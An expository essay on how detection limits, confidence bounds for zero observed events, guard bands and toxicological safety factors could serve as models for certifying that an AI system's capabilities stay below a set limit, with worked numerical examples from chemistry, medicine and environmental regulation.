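# Detection limits and safety factors in other fields as models for certifying AI capability

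## What has to be shown to certify a hazard below a limit

A safety limit is the maximum allowed level of a hazard, such as the amount of mercury in a litre of waste water or the load on a beam. Certifying that something stays below the limit nearly always means reasoning from a few tested cases to many untested ones. A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the result is the same whether the hazard is absent or the test was too weak to detect it.

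Surgeons faced this problem as keyhole surgery spread. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) reviewed well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals. None reported the accident surgeons feared most, an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or death. But the series were small, so the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12% of operations, depending on the series.

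Four professions have long-standing procedures for certifying a hazard below a limit. Analytical chemists determine the smallest amount of a substance their method can reliably detect. Toxicologists look for a dose that causes no observed harm in test animals, then divide it by safety factors to set an acceptable dose for people. Nuclear criticality engineers, who prevent accidental chain reactions in stored or processed uranium and plutonium, check their computer calculations against experiments and leave a margin for error. Structural engineers design a building to carry more than its expected load, by a factor set in building codes.

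AI now raises the same question. Some proposals would set a capability limit, a level of ability above which AI systems would be forbidden or paused, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for related limits. A capability limit is of little use until somebody can certify that a particular system is below it.

The usual instrument is a capability evaluation. Testers choose tasks that require the ability in question, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They give the model instructions, tools and computing time, let it attempt each task (often several times), score the attempts, and compare the score with a threshold. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out an ability, and a model with poor elicitation can score far below what it could do. Many AI safety tests measure something else. *What AI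 Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a kind in which a laboratory puts together hostile prompts and scores the replies for harmfulness. This measures what a model will do when asked, and a model that refuses every request may still have the ability.

### The five parts of a certificate

Waste water makes a good first case, because everything about it is simple. An international guide to measurement, OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), gives the example of an industrial sample that may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology; a joint committee of measurement bodies wrote the text.)

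A certificate for that sample first needs a quantity, here the concentration of dissolved mercury. The guide covers only items with a single measurable property that has essentially one true value. Mercury in a bottle meets that condition, but an AI system's ability may not. Kaur points out that the rate at which a test elicits a behaviour depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way testers sample, and changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

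The second part is the limit, 10 nanograms, which measurement cannot determine. OIML treats the choice as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong.

Third, the test must be sensitive enough to detect the hazard at the limit. A method that cannot detect mercury below 50 nanograms per litre will give a negative result for water at four times the limit.

The fourth part is a margin. Measurements scatter, so a careful laboratory sets its acceptance limit, the highest *measured* value it will pass, below 10 nanograms, perhaps at 8. The 2 nanograms in between are the margin, which the guide calls a "guard band". The guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every systematic error it recognises. Unrecognised errors remain, and the margin may not be wide enough to cover them.

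The last element is the burden of proof, which determines who has to supply the evidence and who bears the result when the evidence is inconclusive. It directly affects the statistics by setting the test's starting assumption.

### Two errors, and a common confusion between two claims

A certifier can mistakenly certify something that is not below the limit (a false pass) or reject something that is below it (a false alarm). Inspectors of manufactured goods call the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people each error harms.

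With a given instrument, a laboratory that moves its acceptance limit to pass less water over the legal limit will also fail more legal water. Suppose the mercury readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 nanogram. If the laboratory passes everything that reads 10 or less, water just over the legal limit passes half the time. Lowering the acceptance limit to 8 cuts that to about 2%, but legal water at 7 nanograms, which almost never failed before, now fails about 16% of the time. A more precise instrument makes this tradeoff less severe. With half the scatter and an acceptance limit of 9, water just over the legal limit still passes only 2% of the time, and water at 7 hardly ever fails.

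Passing a hazard that is above the limit and failing one that is below it rarely do equal harm, so the choice of starting assumption matters. One option is to assume the hazard is below the limit unless the data show otherwise. A test then supports certification if it finds "no significant evidence of the hazard", which becomes more likely as the test gets smaller or more careless. The other option is to assume the hazard is above the limit and require "significant evidence that the hazard is below the limit". A weak test is unlikely to support that claim. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on data quality (EPA 1994) takes the second approach in an example of cadmium testing, where the baseline assumption is that the average exceeds the action level and the data have to show otherwise.

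Medical researchers have often failed to detect a difference and reported that there was none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with injections to close off bleeding veins. A sample-size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the investigators enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a significant result, about the same as if there were no difference. A non-significant result was therefore almost no evidence against such a difference. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

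The same problem occurred in 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after heart attacks, which Altman and Bland also cite. Only five found a statistically significant effect on their own, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Meanwhile, the "negative" results had delayed recognition that the treatment worked.

### Confidence bounds and the rule of three

To make the second claim, a certifier needs an upper confidence bound on how large the hazard could be, given the data. A 95% upper bound comes from a procedure that, over many uses, gives a figure at or above the true value at least 95% of the time. The certifier compares this bound, rather than the best estimate, with the limit.

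When a test has found nothing, the bound takes only a line or two of algebra. Let *p* be the true rate of the event: the chance that one operation injures an artery, or that one attempt by an AI model succeeds at a forbidden task. The chance that a single trial shows no event is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all show no event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This shrinks as *p* grows. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have become a 5% fluke:

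(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Put together, these give *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in a paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Trials, all without an event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance that a true rate of 1% would go unseen |
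|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | practically nil |

Ten clean trials therefore cannot rule out a rate of one in four. A tester can also use the formula to work out how many trials to plan. A limit of 1% requires 299 trials, which is also the number of prompts Kaur gives for keeping false certification of an AI model below 5% at that rate. Each tenfold cut in the limit requires about ten times as many trials.

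Requiring zero events causes many false alarms, in which a system fails even though its true rate is below the limit. Suppose an authority passes only systems that complete 299 trials with no event. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, will fail 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the limit. An authority can reduce false alarms by running more trials and tolerating a few events, but the extra trials cost money.

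Using a looser formula increases the number of trials needed even further. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a framework for certifying AI systems for regulators, relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that holds for any quantity confined to a fixed range. With no events, it gives an upper limit of √(ln 20 / 2*n*). For 299 trials without an event, that limit is 7.1%, against 1.0% from the exact formula, and certifying a 1% limit would take nearly 15,000 trials. The framework's discussion acknowledges that developers might retrain or abandon models that were in fact safe enough. There seems little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality when each trial either succeeds or fails, because the exact formula is available.

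The exact formula still leaves some risk of a false pass. A system whose true rate equals the bound has a 5% chance of producing a clean record. More trials lower the bound, but a system at the new bound still has a 5% chance of passing, because that chance is set by the 95% confidence level.

### Is the upper bound the right number?

Several statisticians think the rule of three is overused. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, imagine a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no harm. The rule gives a ceiling of 3%, but a manager would also want to know the likely risk, which is surely much lower. They propose estimating it as 2/(5*n*), here 0.4%. This estimate is sensible for comparing two ways of running a ward, but it would be a poor test for certification. With a limit of 1%, the estimate falls below the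 limit after 41 clean trials, and a system with a true rate of exactly 1% will produce 41 clean trials about two times in three.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) raises a deeper objection. It takes a Bayesian approach, starting from a probability distribution that expresses what people believed beforehand and updating it with the data. Its example is a new contrast agent for X-rays. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and 167 patients have had the new one without a reaction. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, which nobody in radiology would have thought plausible. If one starts out expecting a risk of 0.15% and 95% sure that it is under 0.75%, the updated 95% ceiling is 0.11%.

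That is a large gain, but most of it comes from the prior belief. A new agent as risky as the old one would still have produced no events in 167 patients 78% of the time. This may not matter much in a clinic, but in certification the party that knows the system best often wants it to pass, and the dispute is over its prior belief. A "neutral" prior does not solve the problem, because Winkler and colleagues show that the usual candidates disagree badly when there are no events, with upper bounds on the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8% for the same 167 patients.

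Their other warning is harder to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound on the false-positive rate gave her roughly a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using the average of the updated distribution gave about 5%. The upper bound made the disease look less likely because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence. Anyone who uses an upper bound in a further calculation therefore has to check that it is still cautious there.

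A Bayesian reading also shows when a clean result is informative. Kaur works this out for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. When comparing a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, a clean run on all 520 prompts cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. When comparing 0.1% with 0.05%, the same result only multiplies those odds by 0.77. A benchmark of this size therefore provides almost no evidence about rare failures, though it can provide a good deal about common ones.

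### What the formula assumes about the trials

Everything so far assumes that the trials are independent, alike, and similar to the cases the certificate will cover. In practice, independence is the first of these assumptions to fail. If testers give an AI model 10 tasks and let it try each one 30 times, they have 300 attempts, and the formula gives a bound of 1%. But if a model that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, the testers have in effect run only 10 trials, and the bound for new tasks of the same kind is 26%.

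Showing that a hazard is below a limit also depends on how well the study looked for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any study that reports no harm how thorough its methods for detecting harm were, how many patients it followed, and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients. If a trial of 3,000 patients recorded no headaches because it never asked about them, the rule would still put the risk of headache below 0.1%.

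AI testing has the same gap, between the attempts testers made and the attempts someone else might make. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives upper bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts, but cautions in its impact statement against reading them as unconditional safety claims. The bounds rest on assumptions about the agent, and about how results carry over from test to use, that audits do not check. Kaur argues that one harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model can produce it, but that a clean record is almost no evidence that it can't, however many prompts were tried, if those prompts would seldom draw the output even from a capable model. A capable model would probably have given the same clean record.

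## What a chemical test can detect, and how to report finding nothing

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how often something happens when nobody has seen it happen. Chemists more often need to know how much of a substance is in a sample, and their instruments can give a reading even when the substance is absent, because electrical noise, traces of contamination and small differences in handling all produce a signal. Chemists therefore have to decide how large a reading must be to count as a detection, and determine how much of the substance must be present before the method is likely to give such a reading.

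For years chemists called both of these the "detection limit" and calculated them in incompatible ways. In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), applied eight common definitions to one simple measurement, a 10-minute count of a radioactive source with a detector that caught 10% of the decays and picked up 20 stray counts a minute. According to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of Currie's paper, the largest answer was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. Two laboratories with identical equipment could therefore have reported very different detection limits.

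### Currie's three levels

Currie's solution was to define three separate levels, all based on the blank, a sample that goes through every step of the analysis but contains none of the substance. Suppose a laboratory has run so many blanks that it knows their average precisely, and subtracts that average from every reading. Blank readings then scatter around zero. Assume they follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation *s*.

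The **critical level** is the reading above which the laboratory reports a detection. In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so a critical level of 1.645*s* will produce a false detection for 5% of blanks.

The **detection limit** is the smallest true amount that the laboratory will detect with 95% probability, so the laboratory will miss that amount 5% of the time. Readings from a sample containing this amount scatter around it. For 95% of them to exceed the critical level, the detection limit must be another 1.645*s* above that level, at 3.29*s*. This calculation assumes that readings scatter as much at the detection limit as they do for a blank.

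The **determination limit** is the amount at which the standard deviation is 10% of the amount itself, which is precise enough for the laboratory to report a reasonably exact figure. If the standard deviation is still *s* at that amount, the limit is 10*s*.

If a method has *s* = 0.2 micrograms per litre, its critical level is 0.33, its detection limit is 0.66 and its determination limit is 2.0. Suppose the law allows at most 0.5 micrograms per litre.

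| True amount (micrograms per litre) | Chance of a "not detected" result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.33 (critical level) | 50% |
| 0.5 (legal limit) | 20% |
| 0.66 (detection limit) | 5% |
| 1.0 | 0.04% |

The method reports "not detected" about 20% of the time for water at the legal limit, and about 9% of the time for water at 0.6, which is illegal. A "not detected" result therefore cannot certify compliance at the 95% level. The laboratory's routine results for clean water would not reveal this problem, because the false detection rate is what the laboratory intended.

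Using one number for both purposes makes this worse. In *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities*, the recommendations of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), Currie (1995) traces a common version of this practice to the spectroscopist H. Kaiser, who set the limit of detection at three standard deviations of the blank as a measure of what a method could find. Chemists then also used it as the threshold for deciding whether they had found anything. With that threshold, a blank gives a false detection only about 0.15% of the time, but the laboratory misses half of all samples that contain an amount equal to the limit, because their readings fall above and below the threshold equally often.

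The multipliers 1.645 and 3.29 are also best-case values. If a laboratory runs a single blank alongside each sample and subtracts the blank's reading from the sample's, both readings have scatter. That multiplies the standard deviation by √2 and raises the detection limit to 4.65*s*, or 0.93 in the example. The limit may be higher still if the laboratory has to estimate *s* from a few blanks. Currie calculates that with five blanks, the true detection limit could be as high as 9.65 times the observed standard deviation (again a 95% upper bound). If the observed standard deviation were 0.2, the laboratory could not rule out a detection limit of 1.9.

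In radioactive counting, if a detector has no background, a single count is enough for a detection. The detection limit is then 3.00 expected counts, the same 3 as in the rule of three, because a source that averages three counts will produce none 5% of the time.

A laboratory compares a result with the critical level after the measurement, but it needs the detection limit beforehand to judge whether the method is worth using. Currie considers this planning the most important use of a detection limit.

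### The EPA's method detection limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016; 40 CFR Part 136, Appendix B), written for laboratories that test waste water, defines the method detection limit as the lowest *measured* concentration that a laboratory can report with 99% confidence as different from a blank. Despite its name, this limit is a critical level in Currie's terms, with false detections held to 1% instead of 5%.

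A laboratory starts with a rough estimate of the limit. It then prepares at least seven blanks and at least seven spiked samples, which are usually clean water with the substance added at a known concentration, typically two to ten times the estimate. Both sets go through every step of the method, in at least three batches on three different dates. The laboratory calculates the standard deviation of the spiked results and multiplies it by Student's *t*, which is 3.143 for seven samples. This factor allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation calculated from so few results, and it falls to 2.365 with 100 samples.

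The blanks supply a second figure. If all of them give a numerical result, the laboratory takes their average and adds *t* times their standard deviation. If only some do, it uses the highest blank result. With 100 or more blanks, it can use the 99th percentile. The method detection limit is the larger of the spike figure and the blank figure. Suppose the seven spikes have a standard deviation of 0.2 micrograms per litre, which gives 3.143 × 0.2 = 0.63. If the blanks have the same standard deviation and average 0.1, they give 0.73, which the laboratory has to use because it is larger.

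None of these steps limits how often the laboratory will miss the substance. In the simpler case where the blanks average zero, the method detection limit is 0.63. A laboratory that reports a detection only above that figure will miss half of the samples that truly contain 0.63. If the true standard deviation is 0.2, this stricter protection against false detections raises the share of samples missed at the legal limit of 0.5 from 20% to about 74%.

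The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs a large water laboratory, dealt with this by adding a second, higher level. In its *New reporting procedures based on long-term method detection levels* (1999), the lower level keeps false detections to 1%. The higher one, called the laboratory reporting level, is the concentration at which the risk of a miss is also no more than 1%. If the scatter is constant, the higher level is about twice the lower one.

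The older version of the EPA procedure had trouble limiting even false detections. It used only spiked samples, and laboratories commonly ran all of them within a few days. USGS's *The Method Detection Limit Procedure of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* explains that this made the limits too low, because one operator using one instrument and one calibration sees much less variation than a busy laboratory does over a year. EPA's question-and-answer page, *Method Detection Limit*, adds that many laboratories ran the samples straight after servicing the instrument, when its replaceable parts were new. In a laboratory study that EPA (2015) published, false detection rates at the method detection limit ranged from 8% to 9.5% for the two methods examined, above the study's acceptable maximum of 3%, which came from a federal advisory committee.

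EPA's *Clean Water Act Methods Update Rule for the Analysis of Effluent* (2017) made the current version law. The rule adds the blanks and spreads the testing over time. Laboratories run at least two spiked samples on each instrument in every quarter in which they use the method, and recalculate the limit at least once every thirteen months. The blanks matter more as detectors improve, because a very sensitive instrument picks up contamination from the laboratory itself. *Comparison of detection limits*, a USGS study of several such procedures, found that limits based on more than 100 blanks often came closer to the 1% target than limits based on spikes.

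Brisson and Rook, who helped develop a standard for air-quality laboratories, write that Europe has embraced Currie's principles but the United States has not. They suggest that one reason is the focus on underlying statistics over practical application. The EPA procedure has the advantage that any competent laboratory can follow it with seven bottles and a table of *t* values. But it was not designed to let a regulator read a result below the EPA limit as "probably not there."

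### Checking the method on the real sample

Everything described above can work in clean water and fail in sewage. The matrix is everything in a sample other than the target substance. Salt, fat or mud may keep some of the substance from reaching the instrument, or weaken the signal from the rest. Other matrices contain something that registers as the target and raises the reading.

A spiked recovery test measures the loss. The laboratory divides the real sample in two, adds a known amount of the substance to one half and analyses both. Suppose the untouched half reads 0.2 micrograms per litre, and the half with an extra 1.0 reads 0.8. The reading rose by 0.6 when it should have risen by 1.0, so the recovery is 60%. (AI testers can do something similar by planting a skill in a model and checking whether their test finds it.)

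At 60% recovery, water at the legal limit of 0.5 gives readings that average 0.3, just under the critical level of 0.33. With the same scatter as before, the laboratory reports "not detected" about 56% of the time instead of 20%. The true detection limit rises from 0.66 to 1.1. Readings from blanks would not change, because blanks contain none of the substance being measured.

The EPA's procedure gives a more extreme example in its guidance on how much to spike. With a recovery of 10%, a spike of 100 micrograms per litre produces an average reading of 10, and the calculated method detection limit may be around 3. That limit is a *measured* concentration. Unless the laboratory corrects for the loss, a reading of 3 corresponds to about 30 micrograms per litre in the water, so someone who took the published limit as a concentration in the water would be wrong by a factor of ten.

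IUPAC's guidelines on the subject describe this correction as contentious and note that customs and legal requirements differ between sectors. The correction matters most for traces of organic substances in complex matrices. Dividing by 0.6 corrects the average but increases the scatter by the same factor, so it does not restore lost sensitivity.

A spike can also make a method look better than it is. The laboratory has only just added the substance, usually in dissolved form, whereas a pollutant that has spent years in river mud may be bound to the particles and much harder to extract. Certified reference materials help with this problem. A specialist body prepares a large batch of a material such as river sediment, uses highly accurate methods to measure how much of the substance it contains, and supplies portions with a certificate. A laboratory analyses a portion as if it were an ordinary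 sample. If the certificate gives 5.0 and the laboratory keeps getting about 4.0, its method has a bias of about −20% on that material.

Reference materials check accuracy only at the certified amount and in the certified matrix. Good results on a sediment with ten times the legal limit would not show that the method can find the substance at the limit, or that it works on sewage. The closest check is to repeat the detection study in the kind of sample the laboratory receives. The EPA procedure has an addendum for this, but the procedure uses clean water by default.

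Currie's recommendations warn generally about checks that cover only part of the measurement process. A detection limit found by feeding prepared solutions to an instrument leaves out losses and contamination during sampling and preparation, so it is likely to be much too low for the whole process. Some instruments also have a threshold built into their hardware or software that discards small signals before anyone sees them. If the software in the example discarded everything below 1.0, there would be almost no false detections, but the detection limit would be 1.33 whatever critical level the laboratory thought it was using.

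### Four ways to report a non-detect

If the original method, with *s* = 0.2 and full recovery, gives 0.10 for one sample and 0.30 for another, both results are below the critical level of 0.33. Both are therefore non-detects, and many laboratories would report them identically.

Laboratories usually report a non-detect as a "less than" value, but they differ in which number they use. "Less than 0.33" is unsafe, because a sample that truly contains 0.33 produces a non-detect half the time. "Less than 0.66" is a valid 95% upper bound for any non-detect from this method, since the largest possible non-detect reading is 0.33 and the bound adds another 0.33, but it is looser than necessary for most of them. The sample that read 0.10 has an upper bound of 0.43, which is below the legal limit of 0.5, while the one that read 0.30 has an upper bound of 0.63, which is above it. Reporting both as "less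 than 0.66" omits the information needed to clear the first sample.

Currie therefore advises laboratories to always report the estimate and its uncertainty, here 0.10 and 0.30, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, rather than reporting a non-detect as zero or as less than the detection limit. The same applies to negative readings, which are common after the laboratory subtracts the blank. Although a concentration of −0.1 is physically impossible, negative readings on clean samples offset the positive ones when the results are averaged. If a laboratory with *s* = 0.2 rounded every negative reading up to zero, a long series of perfectly clean samples would average 0.08.

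This advice has been slow to spread. *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data* (Currie, 1999) still listed biased reporting of non-detects among the field's problems after international bodies had agreed on the definitions. People who use the data often have only the "less than" values and must somehow calculate an average from them.

The simplest method is substitution, which replaces each non-detect with zero, the reporting limit (the value after the "less than" sign), or half the reporting limit. *Methods for Data Below the Reporting Limit*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Methods in Water Resources*, opens with a factory that must keep the average copper in its waste water below a legal standard. Many samples are non-detects. The factory counts them as zero and finds that it complies, but the regulator counts them at the reporting limit and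 finds that the factory does not.

Suppose six of ten samples come back as "less than 1", and the other four measure 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.3. The average is 0.7 if the six are counted as zero, 1.0 if they are counted as half the detection limit, and 1.3 if they are counted as the full limit. Whether the average exceeds a legal standard of 1.1 therefore depends on which substitute is used.

Substituting half the limit has no better basis than substituting zero or the full limit. The chapter calls these methods "not defensible" given the alternatives, and demonstrates the damage with two artificial data sets whose true averages differed. A standard statistical test on the complete data found the difference (*p* = 0.04, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). The chapter then treated every value below 1 as a non-detect, which affected 70% of one group and 23% of the other.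 The test gave *p* = 0.01 with zeros substituted and *p* = 0.19 with the reporting limit, which is no longer significant. *Fabricating data* (Helsel, 2006) reviews two decades of research and concludes that substitution can both hide real patterns and create false ones. Substitution was the most common method in environmental chemistry at the time, but Helsel thinks scientists should generally regard it as unacceptable.

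One use of substitution seems reasonable. EMC, the EPA's centre for measuring emissions, advised users to choose a substitute anywhere from zero to the detection limit, depending on the decision they face. For a certificate, this suggests calculating the average twice, once with zeros and once with the full detection limit. If both averages are below the legal standard, the non-detects cannot change the outcome, provided that the "less than" values are valid upper bounds. If only one average is below the standard, as for the factory, substitution cannot settle the outcome and the user needs a better method or better data.

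Statisticians call "less than" values censored data, and have several methods for them that do not invent numbers. One is maximum likelihood. The user assumes a shape for the distribution of concentrations, often a lognormal curve (one in which the logarithms follow a bell curve), and looks for the version of that curve that makes the whole data set most probable. A measured value *x* contributes the height of the curve at *x*, written *f*(*x*). A non-detect contributes the probability of falling below its reporting limit *r*, written *F*(*r*). For the ten copper samples, the quantity to maximise is

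*f*(1.2) × *f*(1.5) × *f*(2.0) × *f*(2.3) × *F*(1)⁶.

Maximum likelihood treats the six non-detects as values below 1, which is all the laboratory found out about them. Its drawback is that it has to assume a shape for the distribution. According to the chapter, it estimates medians and other percentiles very well with 25 or 50 samples, even when the real distribution is not quite lognormal. It estimates averages less well, because they depend heavily on the few largest values, and with 15 samples or fewer the estimates can be badly off. For averages, the chapter recommends a mixed method, which keeps the measured values as they are and uses a fitted curve only to fill in the part below the limit.

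Other methods use ranks and don't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. To compare two sites, the user can treat all non-detects as tied for lowest place and test whether one site's samples tend to rank higher. This works well with a single reporting limit, but with several limits the order becomes unclear, because a result of "less than 10" could be above or below 5.

All of these methods need some detections. In the chapter's example of seven samples, three are reported as less than 1, three as less than 10 and one as less than 50. The median is below 10, but no method can estimate the average. When every result is a non-detect, the only evidence is the upper bounds, which are only as good as the detection limits used to set them.

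### Guard bands

A laboratory that reports estimates with uncertainties still has to turn them into a pass or a fail. The joint committee behind the guide with the mercury example, JCGM (2012), gives the formula. If *T* is the legal limit, *y* the measured value and *u* its standard uncertainty (the standard deviation that describes how far off the measurement may be), the probability that the sample complies is

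Φ((*T* − *y*)/*u*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. The formula assumes that nobody knew much about the sample beforehand.

If the limit is 1.0 and the standard uncertainty is 0.1, a reading of 0.90 is below the limit, but the probability of compliance is only Φ(1), or 84%. To reach 95%, the reading has to be 1.645 standard uncertainties below the limit, at about 0.84. This value is called the acceptance limit, and the gap of 0.16 between the two limits is the guard band. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, describes a guard band as "basically a safety factor built into the measurement decision process".

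ILAC lists several commonly used widths, each a multiple of the expanded uncertainty *U*. *U* is twice the standard uncertainty, so it is 0.2 here. The last column shows how much each width disadvantages someone whose sample complies comfortably.

| Guard band | Acceptance limit | Highest risk that a passed sample is over the limit | Chance that a sample truly at 0.75 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% | 0.6% |
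| 0.83*U* | 0.83 | 5% | 20% |
| *U* | 0.80 | 2.5% | 31% |
| 1.5*U* | 0.70 | 0.16% | 69% |
| 3*U* | 0.40 | under 1 in a million | nearly 100% |

A reading of 0.82 passes under the second rule but fails under the third, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement. A customer who chooses the rule also bears its risk.

The risks in the third column apply to a reading that falls exactly on the acceptance limit. They are the maximum risks for a single sample, and the average over many samples can be far lower. If a factory's instruments almost never come near the limit, even a rule with no guard band may wrongly pass less than 2% of them overall. ILAC warns that a single instrument that passes under such a rule can still have close to a 50% chance of being over the limit. The average is a fair basis for a decision only if the next item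 comes from the same population.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Anti-doping laboratories report an athlete only if the reading exceeds the permitted threshold by more than 1.645 standard uncertainties, and police need a high degree of confidence that a driver was over the speed limit before they issue a ticket. If the limit is 1.0 and the standard uncertainty is 0.1, a reading above 1.16 would prove a violation and a reading below 0.84 would prove compliance. A reading in between proves neither, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

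The recovery test has to come first, because an unnoticed loss of the substance can make all of these guard bands ineffective except the widest. If the method recovers only 60% of the substance, a sample that contains 1.2 will give readings around 0.72. It will pass about 88% of the time with a guard band of 0.16 and about 79% with one of 0.20.

### When a laboratory gains from a weak test

Suppose the legal limit is again 0.5 and a factory's waste water contains 0.8. The factory chooses and pays the laboratory, and the authority accepts "not detected" as a pass. A good method with *s* = 0.1 will detect the substance practically every time. A poor one with *s* = 0.5 has a critical level of 0.82 and reports "not detected" 52% of the time. With *s* = 1.0 this rises to 80%, and as the method gets worse it approaches 95%, the rate for pure water. The factory can therefore pass by choosing a poor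 method, without anyone falsifying results, and the laboratory can still truthfully state that it keeps false detections to 5%.

How people treat non-detects in an average can strengthen or reverse this incentive. Counting them as zero rewards an insensitive method, since more samples become zeros, while counting them at the full reporting limit penalises it. The effect of counting them at half the limit depends on the data, which is another reason to distrust that practice.

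The direct remedy is for the authority to fix the required sensitivity in advance, based on the consequences of a miss rather than on the instruments available. Currie calls the level that a method has to reach the "requisite limit", and illustrates it with a hypothetical programme to predict earthquakes from radon gas. Society decides how much loss it will accept from unpredicted earthquakes, and that sets the smallest earthquake the programme must not miss. The method's detection limit must then be no higher than the radon level corresponding to that earthquake.

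For the waste water, the authority could require a detection limit of at most 0.5. The detection limit is 3.29*s*, so the method's standard deviation, *s*, must be 0.15 or less. Water at or above the legal limit will then test as "not detected" no more than 5% of the time, so the authority can accept that result as a certificate.

A guard band that grows with the laboratory's uncertainty also gives this protection. With *s* = 0.2, the acceptance limit is 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17. The sample that read 0.10 passes and the one that read 0.30 fails, although both are non-detects. With *s* = 0.5, the acceptance limit drops to −0.32, and even pure water would fail about three times in four, so a factory with clean water has a reason to pay for a better method. The two remedies coincide at *s* = 0.15, where the critical level and the acceptance limit are both about 0.25. Below that value of *s*, every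 non-detect passes.

Some regulators prefer to cap the uncertainty rather than use a guard band, so that whether a sample passes does not depend on which laboratory tested it. ILAC cites international rules for flow meters that require the expanded uncertainty of a test to be less than one fifth of the largest error allowed for the meter. The anti-doping rule avoids the same problem by basing the guard band on the largest uncertainty allowed for any laboratory, so every laboratory uses the same band.

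When a detection limit is required, a laboratory may be tempted to claim a better one than it achieves in practice, for example by running the study on a freshly serviced instrument or by quoting the figure for clean water when its samples are sewage. The requirement therefore must be backed by other checks, above all spikes at or near the legal limit, in the real matrix, on ordinary working days.

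EPA rules require those who apply for or hold discharge permits to use "sufficiently sensitive" methods, but a permit may set a limit too low for any approved method to measure. EPA then advises the permit holder to use the most sensitive approved method. This removes the incentive to choose a poor test, and it may be the only workable rule for a factory that has to operate until a better method is approved. However, a non-detect from that method does not show that the discharge is below its limit.

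## How toxicologists get from a tested dose to a permitted one

Toxicologists set limits to prevent harm in people, but they cannot measure that harm the way a chemist measures a regulated substance in waste water, because it would be unethical to dose people until they fall ill. Instead, they dose animals, usually at levels far above those people encounter, and work down from the results. The procedure has five steps: choose a harmful effect to guard against, give several groups of animals different doses, use the results to find a starting dose, divide it by uncertainty factors, and compare the answer with the amount people take in.

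The calculation can be a single division. Sucrose acetate isobutyrate (E 444) keeps flavouring oils evenly spread through soft drinks. In long-term studies, rats showed no harm even at the highest dose tested, 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day). In *Re‐evaluation of sucrose acetate isobutyrate (E 444) as a food additive* (2016), a European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) panel divided that dose by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake of 20 mg/kg/day for people. If the highest dose tested had been 500 mg/kg/day, the same calculation would have given an acceptable daily intake of 5 mg/kg/day.

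### Choosing the effect and the doses

The panel first had to decide what counted as harm. E 444 had affected the livers of dogs, but two earlier committees thought this had little relevance to people, and the panel agreed. If it had disagreed, it could have based the limit on the dog results instead of the rat results.

Toxicologists usually look for the "critical effect", the first harmful effect (or known forerunner of one) to appear in the most sensitive species as the dose rises. A limit that prevents that effect should prevent all the others. EPA's *Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes Document* (2002), which makes recommendations but is not binding guidance, questions this reliance on a single effect. Cadmium, for example, first causes protein to appear in the urine, then also impairs the kidneys' filtering, and at higher doses softens the bones as well.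 Each effect can have its own dose-response curve. The review therefore recommends calculating a provisional limit for every relevant effect, then choosing a final value that protects against all of them.

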